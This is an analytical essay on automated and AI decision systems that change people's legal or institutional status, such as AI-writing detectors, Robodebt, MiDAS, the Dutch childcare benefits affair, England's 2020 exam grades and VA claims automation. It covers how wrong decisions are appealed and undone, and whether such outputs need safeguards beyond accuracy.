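AI detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A high score changes a student's status only when a university relies on it to withhold a result or record misconduct. Unlike plagiarism software, which can identify the copied source, a detector gives the student nothing to compare with her essay.

Even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, after calculating that the company's claimed 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 the university had submitted the year before. Some students face a higher risk. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, which on average flagged 61% of 91 English-test essays that people had written before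 ChatGPT existed. Newer detectors may do better, but a student can't tell from her score whether it is a mistake.

A student's best defence is usually evidence that the detector didn't use, such as drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history. Someone who wrote her essay in one sitting, in a program that doesn't save earlier versions, may have none of these. She could show that other detectors give different results for the same essay. This resembles the argument from conflicting models, but is weaker because the detectors may not be equally accurate.

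The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. Some students had to hand over notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. One nursing student's transcript read "results withheld" for months while she was applying for jobs, and the university eventually cleared her. Like reversal rates, the dismissal rate doesn't show how often the detector was wrong. Some innocent students may also have confessed to end the process.

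### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote point out that developers and institutions must show that a model is reliable in general, while the affected person has to find the error in her own case. This is hard when the institution holds the records. Australia's Robodebt scheme asked people to disprove debts with payslips that could be years old, and those who had thrown them away had little evidence to offer.

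Appeals Centre Europe's default rulings put the burden on the platform instead, which loses if it doesn't produce the content. This is fair to users who can't get the evidence, but some who win this way will have broken the rules. An institution could take a middle course based on Huang and Grote's two standards. A claimant would only have to show a serious possibility of error, for example with a payslip that conflicts with the file. The institution would then have to prove its finding from the evidence or withdraw it.

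What happens to claimants while they wait for a hearing also matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because the recipient may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. The Court weighed the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of error and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government. To judge the risk of error, it considered reversal rates, which ranged from 58.6% to 3.3% depending on which decisions the parties counted. Using the lower figure as an error rate assumes that every unappealed denial was correct.

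Suppose 100 people appeal against losing 500 a month, the appeals take three months, and 80 succeed. If payments continue during the appeals, the office pays 120,000 on time to people who were entitled to it and 30,000 to people who weren't. It may try to recover the 30,000, and the fear of having to repay could discourage people with good cases from accepting the payments or appealing. Continuing payments also doesn't help people whose first application was refused, because they weren't receiving any.

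### AI tools that help people appeal

Language models have made it much easier to write an appeal. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts a letter from a patient's denial notice and medical details. In the example with 1,000 wrong denials, most errors went uncorrected because 900 patients never appealed, and such tools address that problem.

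If AI tools raised the share of 1,000 wrongly denied patients who appeal from 10% to 30%, and 80% of their appeals still succeeded, the insurer would correct 240 wrong denials instead of 80. The success rate might fall, because people whose denials were correct would also appeal more often and reviewers would have less time per case. But the insurer would correct fewer errors than it does now only if the success rate for wrongly denied patients fell below about 27%.

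A well-written letter can't replace a missing payslip or version history. A letter written with AI may also cite a medical study that doesn't exist, which could damage a patient's credibility in an otherwise strong case. And if insurers use AI to answer letters that patients wrote with AI, an appeal may no longer get the human attention that made it worth filing.

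## How are wrong decisions undone once they have taken effect?

A wrong decision stands until someone with the authority revokes it, even if everyone involved accepts that it was a mistake. Revoking it doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime. If a benefits office withdraws its refusal of the claimant with two paydays, she may get three months of back payments, but she won't get back the flat she lost when she couldn't pay the rent.

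An institution that has made a wrong decision may have to revoke it, give the person what it took or withheld, and compensate them for any further harm. Different bodies often control these steps. For instance, a benefits tribunal can usually cancel a debt, but someone who wants damages for a ruined credit record normally has to sue.

### Void decisions, voidable decisions and time limits

The law treats a void decision as never having had any effect, while a voidable decision has effect until someone with authority sets it aside. Courts are more likely to treat a decision as void if the official had no power to make it or skipped a legally required step. A decision based on a factual mistake normally remains in effect until the office revises it or an appeal succeeds. Countries differ on which decisions are void and which are voidable.

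In *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002), the High Court of Australia let a tribunal replace its own ruling. A student had asked the tribunal to review the cancellation of his visa, then sent word that he was too ill to attend the hearing. The message didn't reach the tribunal member, who ruled against him in his absence. When the tribunal discovered the mistake, it held a hearing and ruled in his favour. The minister argued that the tribunal had used up its power to decide the case, but the court held that the first ruling was legally no decision at all.

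People can rarely ignore a void decision. In *Smith v East Elloe Rural District Council* (1956), an English landowner alleged that a council had taken her property in bad faith. She had missed the six-week limit for challenging the order, and the House of Lords held by three to two that she could no longer do so. Lord Radcliffe wrote that such an order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead", so it works like any other until someone gets a court to quash it. An unlawful debt notice also looks like a lawful one, and the agency may take money from the recipient's wages while she looks for a lawyer.

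Time limits protect people who have relied on a decision, such as the student who got the last place on a course, and they provide the finality that Searle thought institutions need. They are harder to defend when a hidden software fault caused the wrong decision. If an office wrongly refuses people at a steady rate for four years before anyone finds the fault, and each person has three months to appeal, the deadline will have passed for about 94% of them. Some laws make exceptions. For example, American veterans can ask at any time to have a final benefits decision revised if it contains a "clear and unmistakable error", and the correction takes effect from the date of the original decision.

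Most of the best-documented mass errors came from simple rules or statistics rather than modern AI, but they are still relevant because an institution has to revoke a wrong status the same way whatever software produced it.

### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Australia bases many welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 the government automatically compared welfare and tax records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. When the tax record gave an annual total, the software divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

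Suppose a student works for half the year, earning 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or 26,000 in total. For the other half she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her income over the year assigns 1,000 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 while on benefits. That discrepancy is a reason to ask her about it, and the scheme did so by letter. But if she didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the system could use the average to calculate a debt. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases officials had previously handled in a year.

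*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment on the first class action, found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Individual challenges to Australia's Robodebt scheme succeeded for years without stopping it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people couldn't cite his. Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, and the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department also cancelled Deanna Amato's debt, but she was still claiming interest on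 a tax refund it had taken. In November 2019 the department conceded her case, and the court declared that the averaged figures could not support the debt.

That month the government stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it began cancelling and refunding the debts without making people apply. It also settled the class action. The first settlement provided $112 million in interest, including legal costs, and declarations that some of the decisions "were not validly made", according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. When he approved it, Justice Murphy observed that saying ministers should have known the scheme was unlawful was different from proving that they did know.

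A royal commission then uncovered evidence that the class action had lacked. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and described the doubts government lawyers had about averaging before the scheme began. The class action's lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay more. Beach (2026) approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, which describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". The court had to set aside the original settlement first, so finality hindered the remedy as well as the original appeals.

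The new settlement is worth up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the compensation, which works out to an average of $3,800 each. The deadline to register was 6 March 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who missed it would get no compensation, although the court allowed late applications until May. Gordon Legal, the law firm the court appointed to run the settlement, expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 but not to start the individually assessed ones until mid-2028. By then the repair will have taken about twice as long as robodebt ran. Compensation also can't undo the worst of the harm, which SBS reports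 included suicides.

### MiDAS: a discrepancy treated as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages and drew a more serious conclusion, that people had claimed benefits by fraud. Its $52 million computer system, MiDAS, made these decisions automatically from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023).

Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeal, described how MiDAS worked. It compared their reports with employers' records and could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who found a job in the last month appeared to have worked the whole quarter. It then sent multiple-choice questions to the person's online account, including whether she had intentionally given false information, and gave her ten days to answer. Many people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts,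 but MiDAS treated a failure to answer as grounds for finding fraud. The agency then demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Even a correctly identified discrepancy shows only that the agency may have overpaid someone. Fraud also requires intent to deceive, which a wage record or an unanswered message doesn't establish.

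When the state reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, it reversed 93% of them. Among findings with some human involvement, the error rate was 44%. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the agency's problems went beyond automation, since it wrongly accused nearly half the people whose files its staff had handled. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged it had not had a human check the computer's conclusions.

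The agency ended automatic findings in 2015, after claimants sued in federal court and federal officials raised concerns. It refunded about $21 million, but a separate class action for damages, also begun in 2015, took more than eight years. People who sue the state for such harm must give notice within six months, and part of the dispute was about when that period began. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began when the state took someone's property, rather than on the date of the fraud finding. Two of the three lead plaintiffs therefore met the deadline, but the third missed it because the state had started taking his wages more than six months before he acted. State of Michigan (2022) confirms that the ruling reduced the number of people who could be paid.

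In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency for about 3,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that they were to receive more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed from them. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge congratulated the lawyers on a full recovery for everyone they could represent within the limits set by the Supreme Court. The agency had initially estimated that the automatic fraud findings affected upwards of 40,000 people. Some of those outside the settlement had paid nothing or already had refunds, so the two figures don't show how many went without money they were owed, but the time limit did exclude people with valid complaints.

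### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials signed many of the decisions in the Dutch case, and courts upheld them. The Netherlands gives a childcare allowance to parents, who pay part of the cost themselves. The tax office read the law as all or nothing. For example, if a family received 10,000 in a year but could prove only 300 of the 500 it had to pay the childminder itself, the office would demand the whole 10,000 back. It did this between 2004 and 2019, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

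From 2013 the tax office used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that the officials weren't told why a family had scored highly. The tax office has also admitted that it gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The repayment rule was older than the model and would have ruined a family however the office had selected its file, so NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) oversimplifies when it blames the affair on an algorithm.

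Toeslagen, the agency that now runs the repairs, accepts that officials often assumed from the start that parents were not entitled and gave them little or no chance to show otherwise (its *Compensation scheme* uses the word "biased"). For years, even a well-run appeal could not help these parents, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the tax office. The court abandoned that reading only in October 2019 and has since acknowledged that it should have done so sooner.

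Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two members of parliament who kept asking questions, brought the Dutch childcare benefit scandal into the open from 2018. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. More than 50,000 parents were wrongly accused, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, a count that includes any who would have been removed anyway.

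The Dutch government tried to speed up the repair by paying €30,000 to anyone who passed a "light check". DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 68,376 people had come forward by January 2024 and 33,335 had passed. Those who passed could then ask for a fuller assessment of their losses. The state also took over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts. But the fuller assessments stalled. By early September 2024 the agency had received about 12,000 objections and settled only 3,600, and it proposed to buy out the remaining objectors for €5,000 each, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). Estimates of the total cost of the repair ran as high as €14 billion that year.

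The light check has caused new errors. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports, citing seven people involved and internal documents, that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. At €30,000 or more each, that is at least €600 million. A stricter check would have saved much of this money, but genuine victims would have had to prove their innocence to the same government again and wait longer to be paid.

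### England's 2020 exam grades

The government cancelled England's summer 2020 exams during the pandemic. Schools instead sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual feared that these grades would be too generous. For all but small groups, its model relied on the ranking and on the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams.

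Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where about one in 20 has failed each year, and their earlier results are similar to those of previous years' pupils. The model predicts one fail and assigns it to the pupil the school ranked last, even if her teachers expected her to get a C. One fail may be a good prediction for the group, but other people's results are a poor reason to fail her.

On 13 August students in England received their A-level grades, which universities use to confirm places. Ofqual's model had lowered about 39% of the schools' grades, mostly by one grade. Schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. Two days later Ofqual published guidance on using mock exams in appeals, then withdrew it within hours. On 17 August it abandoned the model's results and gave students the higher of the school's grade and the model's. English ministers had just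 seen Scotland reverse its own results a week after publishing them.

Issuing new grades was easier than finding university places for the students affected. UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice universities now had the grades to meet their offers. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but universities still had limited laboratories and bedrooms, and some asked students to wait a year. The reversal also made the grades less meaningful. The share of A-level entries awarded an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%, and some of those grades were probably higher than the students would have earned in an exam. England, like the Netherlands, therefore repaired the damage quickly by accepting errors in people's favour.

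### Automated claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) still uses its automated claims tool, Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and government records for important evidence and summarizes it for the employee who rates the veteran's disability. The tool is part of a $485 million contract with IBM and covers more than 170 of the department's diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. The employee makes the decision, but a medical record missing from the summary can lead to a denial, like the missing arrest in the asylum example.

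*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports VA employees' accounts that the VA's claims automation tool makes mistakes that can lead to delayed or denied benefits. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It helped him process more claims, but he often had to find evidence that it had missed. The department's inspector general had reported similar problems from an early trial in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023).

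According to FedScoop, the department's acting deputy chief information officer told a congressional hearing in July that trained staff decide all disability claims and that the software only supports them. The department also says it improved the tool after the 2023 review, and The War Horse reports that the inspector general has accepted its progress. The department has cut the number of claims waiting more than 125 days by over 70% since the start of 2025.

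Accuracy figures don't settle the dispute. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that, by the department's own measure, about 83% of claims were free of errors in August 2026, up from a low of about 79% in 2024. An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that the office's auditors find more errors than the department does, because the department uses a limited checklist. Denials rose from 35% of claims in the 2024 fiscal year to 39% in late 2025. But the department had also made overtime compulsory, lost experienced staff and pressured employees to meet targets, and nobody has published figures that separate the tool's errors from the employees' errors.

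A veteran who thinks the tool missed something has to raise the issue in her own case. John Cordle, a former naval officer, filed a claim for sleep apnea in 2022 and received three denials before an appeal board approved it in late 2025, raising his benefit by $1,400 a month. His account does not connect the denials to the tool, but his case shows how long it can take to correct even one human decision.

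The department does let software decide some other claims. The software can grant monthly payments to the survivors of veterans who died from service-related conditions without any employee involved. The VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 such grants. Most of the survivors were entitled to the money, but nearly every decision or letter had a legal or procedural defect, and at least 2% led to wrong payments. The central estimate was about 5%, but the auditors reported the lower figure because the sample contained only nine of these errors. The department maintained that the decisions met all legal requirements, but agreed to revise its quality checks and improve the letters.

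In a separate audit described by MeriTalk, the inspector general estimated that 83% of 12,500 automated burial claims contained an error, mainly in reimbursing the cost of transporting the body. The software denied some transport claims that it should have passed to an employee. About 2,000 errors left survivors underpaid by a total of $1.9 million.

### Why the exam grades took days and the others took years

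| Case | Time before it stopped | What the affected person had to show | Did a person decide each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | More than four years | Actual earnings in each fortnight, from old payslips | Often not |
| **MiDAS** | 23 months | That she had not committed fraud, within ten days | No, for the automatic findings |
| **Dutch childcare benefits** | Up to 15 years | Every childcare cost and contribution | Generally yes, after software had scored many of the files |
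| **2020 A-level grades** | Four days | An error in the school's data, which only the school could raise | No, the model overrode teachers' grades |
| **Veterans' claims tool** | Still in use | Which evidence the decision overlooked | Yes, from a summary that software prepared |

Having a person decide each case doesn't explain why some wrong decisions were undone faster than others. Dutch officials dealt with families individually for years, while the model that lasted four days had replaced human judgement.

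The exam errors were visible to everyone at once. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, and schools could immediately compare them with the grades they had submitted. By that afternoon, journalists could report the national share of lowered grades and name individual students who had lost places. Robodebt letters, by contrast, arrived separately over four years. A recipient who had worked in a café while claiming benefits couldn't tell whether she had misreported her hours or the government had misread them. People accused of cheating may also not want to tell others. Some people accused through MiDAS didn't find out until the state took their tax refund.

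The exam boards also had replacement grades ready, because schools had already submitted one for every student, whereas correcting a Robodebt figure properly meant reconstructing the person's earnings fortnight by fortnight. A slow inquiry would have been useless to the students because universities were filling their places within days, while a debt could remain in dispute for years.

Money mattered as well. Higher grades cost the treasury little at first. Robodebt was meant to save money, and the government had already budgeted for the savings, so admitting the error meant giving them up and repaying what it had collected. Many exam students also had parents and head teachers who knew how to complain, while most people on unemployment benefit have no such help. Five cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed.

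### One error repeated in thousands of cases

Appeals correct scattered human errors better than they correct a fault in a shared system. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims at random, and a different official with the same error rate reconsiders each refusal. Only one valid claim in 400 would be refused twice. But if a program wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims because it counts two paydays as one month's earnings, running it again gives the same result. An official who reconsiders the claim will repeat the mistake unless she questions the program's rule. The Dutch families had this problem because the courts accepted the tax office's reading of the law.

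A shared error also affects the same people repeatedly. Someone refused by a careless official this month may get a more careful one next time, but the program will refuse a claimant paid every four weeks whenever two of her paydays fall in the same month, which happens at least once a year.

Revoking a wrong decision does not necessarily correct the others that relied on it. The Dutch tax office shared the details of supposed fraudsters with other government departments. If a housing office has copied a fraud label into its files, or a bank has refused a mortgage because of the resulting debt, each has to find and correct its own record or decision. Human errors can spread this way too, but a system that creates thousands of false labels could leave every connected office with thousands of corrections.

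An institution has more reason to defend an error that affects many decisions than one that affects a single case. If an official misreads a payslip, the institution can admit it and repay one person. Once Australia conceded that averaging income can't prove a debt, it lost the basis for the whole Robodebt scheme. This helps explain why the department wiped the debts of people who sued, which cost it little as long as no court ruled on the method.

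One advantage of shared errors is that a single change can correct them for everyone. Some British claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, lost money because two monthly paydays fell in one assessment period, usually when an employer paid early to avoid a weekend. Four working mothers challenged this, and in June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government's failure to provide for such cases was irrational. The government amended the regulations that November and didn't have to retrain thousands of officials, because the fault was in the rule.

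When a system repeats the same error across many cases, past mistakes are easier to trace, provided the institution has kept its records. Australia could list the people whose debts it had calculated from averaged income and refund them before most had complained. Scattered mistakes have no common feature to search for, so the institution has to review files one by one to find them.

But someone has to be willing to make the change. In April 2020, the month before the VA began automating death benefits, an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate and left out other evidence. The office in charge concluded that the certificate and the notification letter together satisfied the law, and it closed the report within the month. Inspectors found the same omission in decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar errors when they checked 20 more from autumn 2025.

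## Do status-changing outputs need requirements that informative ones do not?

People disagree about whether an exam board's results system must meet requirements that don't apply to a tutor's chatbot, such as proper authorisation, reasons and a way to appeal. The argument that it must has four premises:

1. A status-changing output takes effect even if it is false, and the affected person can't escape it by disbelieving it.
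2. An institution that issues such outputs has power over people, so it must be able to show that it has the authority to issue them, follows its rules and corrects its mistakes.
3. Accuracy alone does not meet those conditions.
4. Safeguards such as reasons and appeals do meet them, at a cost worth paying.

If all four premises are true, status-changing outputs need alignment requirements that informative outputs don't. No single author defends the whole argument, and some authors whose work supports one premise would apply those requirements to a different set of outputs.

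### More than one way to be wrong

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) applies Searle's five kinds of speech act to chatbots and argues that no single standard fits them all. The statement "It's raining" is valid if it is raining. Advice is valid if it serves an end that the listener has reason to pursue. A performative, the paper's term for a declaration, is valid if reality changes to match the words. An ordinary person who declares war on France changes nothing, because they lack the authority to do so. Most performatives from a chatbot fail for the same reason, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that conversational agents should avoid them in most contexts.

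This advice suits the tutor's chatbot, but it offers little guidance for the results system, which does have authority. If the board publishes a fail for a script that deserved a pass, the fail is still a valid performative by their test, because the candidate has officially failed. But a grade is also a finding about a script, so it has to meet the standard for assertions, which is truth. Their account therefore supports the first premise, but it adds authority as a further standard rather than replacing truth.

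### Equal losses, different remedies

The main objection to separate requirements is that harm depends on what is at stake, not on whether an output informs people or changes their status. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion, he may die as a result. A wrong mark on a minor piece of coursework may do the student no harm.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. His legal position had not changed, because the contract never existed, but the false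 promise hurt him more than many real changes of status would have.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, give this objection a theoretical basis. They separate what an utterance does, such as requesting or declaring, from its effects on the world, and classify every harm from a language system as an effect. On that view, anyone trying to prevent harm should look at the effects, whatever kind of utterance produced them.

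One way to test the objection is to keep the loss the same and change only the kind of output. Suppose a claimant qualifies for a $4,000 benefit. In one case, an independent chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, so she doesn't apply. In the other, she applies and the benefits office's system wrongly refuses her. She loses $4,000 either way. After the chatbot's mistake, she can still apply and the office is free to pay her, whereas the refusal stands until someone with authority changes it.

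More accurate software would help her in both cases. A right of appeal helps only against the refusal, because the chatbot made no decision that anyone could withdraw. The best reply to the objection is therefore that the stakes determine how much protection someone should have, but which protections can work depends on the kind of output.

American constitutional law draws a similar line. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a local woman for a year. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a hearing first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent about 800 merchants a flyer with names and photographs of "active shoplifters", including Edward Davis, who had been arrested once but not convicted. The Court ruled that he had no constitutional right to a hearing because the flyer damaged his reputation without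 removing any legal right, whereas the notices had taken away Constantineau's right to buy alcohol. Davis could still sue for defamation, a remedy for false statements.

A Canadian tribunal treated a chatbot's mistake in much the same way in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. He needed compensation for relying on false information, and appealing the chatbot's answer would have been pointless.

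*Paul v. Davis* also shows how harsh the line between changing someone's status and informing others about him can be, since a flyer calling someone a shoplifter could lose him his job without changing his legal status. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) proposes extending safeguards to scores, so that regulators could test scoring systems and people could challenge scores that misclassify them. The *SCHUFA* judgment already provides some of these safeguards for credit scores.

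Legislators often consider both whether an output changes someone's status and how much is at stake. Article 22 of the GDPR requires both a decision and a legal or similarly significant effect. Colorado will require explanations of "consequential decisions" from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A law based only on stakes would give someone asking about chest pain a right of appeal that is no use to them, while one based only on status would require the same safeguards for a one-point coursework error as for a lost pension.

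### What people with power owe

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Someone can use power for good ends and still lack the right to use it, or use it improperly. Lazar therefore asks separately what the power achieves, how its holder exercises it, and who holds it. A benefits system that refuses only ineligible people achieves a good result, but it may still have broken the published rules or made decisions that nobody authorised it to make.

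The people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders use it properly. Lazar imagines a town whose residents decide to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by can't tell the constable from any other stranger, so has no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Similarly, a government that wants a program to refuse claims has to let the public check who authorised the program and which rules it applies.

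Lazar believes that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. An institution might meet this duty by explaining its whole decision system to the public or, where secrecy matters, to elected representatives. It wouldn't need to send each affected person a detailed letter, especially when many minor decisions add up to a large effect, as with millions of small restrictions on posts.

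This argument supports the second premise, but it also applies to much more than status-changing outputs. Lazar's examples of governing include ranking search results, recommending posts and deciding which requests a chatbot will refuse. If Lazar is right, a search engine's operator may owe the public an explanation of how it ranks information about an election, although the results change nobody's status. Issuing status-changing outputs is a clear sign that an institution has power over people, but institutions can also have that power without issuing them.

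*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends an individual right to explanation in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. This condition is closer to the distinction between informing people and changing their status. A pupil can stop using a tutor's chatbot, but someone without an income can't simply choose a different benefits office.

The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and get decision-makers to correct mistakes. For example, a benefits claimant might comment on a proposed earnings limit, decide whether to take extra shifts, or dispute the earnings figure in her file. She needs to know the rule to do any of these well.

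People often need more than evidence of a mistake to object to a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and didn't get any of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because of Behm's bipolar disorder and complained to the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh points out that most people wouldn't have known how to interpret "red". They need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, so that they can object if, for example, an employer uses credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy.

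Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. He recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh answers that a general description of the rules is enough. An institution could keep a complex model but explain it with a simpler one that usually gives the same results.

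That lowers the cost, but the simple model may not always match the complex one. If they agree in 95% of cases, then in the other 5% the explanation describes a rule that would have produced a different decision. Those cases may well include many of the mistakes that people most need to contest. An institution could check for disagreement before sending each letter and examine those cases separately, but it couldn't use the simple rule to explain them.

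Vredenburgh's argument applies to human bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. One of its main examples is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials never tell the defendant what he is accused of. The second premise therefore supports requirements for anyone who changes people's status. A safeguard that applies only to AI needs a further reason, such as that one program can repeat the same error in thousands of cases.

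### Would an accurate machine be enough?

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and wider social effects. It finds that none justifies a general right. People may also reject good machines out of unease. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

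Huq would not let machines make ethical judgements or predict things that nobody can measure properly. Elsewhere, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. This right would focus attention more on how well the whole system performs and less on whether a person signed a particular result.

Appeals by individuals can even make the overall results worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students receive grades that are wrongly low. Ten of them appeal and win, but so do 30 students whose low grades were correct, because their parents write persuasive letters. There are now 70 wrong grades instead of 50, of which 40 are still too low and 30 are too high.

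This is a good argument for auditing whole systems and training the people who hear appeals, but a weak one for abolishing appeals. Calibration is a property of groups, so even a well-calibrated fraud model gives high scores to some innocent people, who need a way to clear their names. An audit that found the right number of errors wouldn't identify those people. They may have payslips that weren't in the model's data.

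Huq's disagreement with the four-premise argument is also narrower than it looks. Huq rejects human ratification as a general requirement, which is compatible with holding status-changing outputs to stricter standards than a chatbot's advice. The article is about state decisions that give people benefits or coerce them, and the right it proposes includes due process.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-authors make a broader case for automation. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American agencies could use machine learning within existing constitutional and administrative law. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai described human decision-making as a kind of algorithm, with known faults such as fatigue, bias and poor memory. They therefore argued that agencies should compare a program with the officials it would replace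 rather than with an ideal decision-maker.

There is strong evidence that officials can be inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A program that treated similar cases alike would stop outcomes from depending on which judge an applicant happened to get, even if it still made mistakes.

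Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle. They also argue that automation can change the decision by favouring whatever is easy to measure. Software that assesses asylum claims might count inconsistent dates because it can detect them, while a good judge would consider why a frightened person might confuse dates. This reply is stronger for asylum than for a benefit with a fixed earnings limit, and it may weaken as models get better at interpreting what people tell them.

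Flawed officials need safeguards too, so the case for safeguards on AI decisions doesn't depend on the limits of current models. Asylum applicants in Miami can already appeal judges' decisions. If a program made half as many mistakes as the judges, that would be a good reason to use it and perhaps to fund fewer appeals. But the people it misjudged would need a remedy as much as those the judges misjudged.

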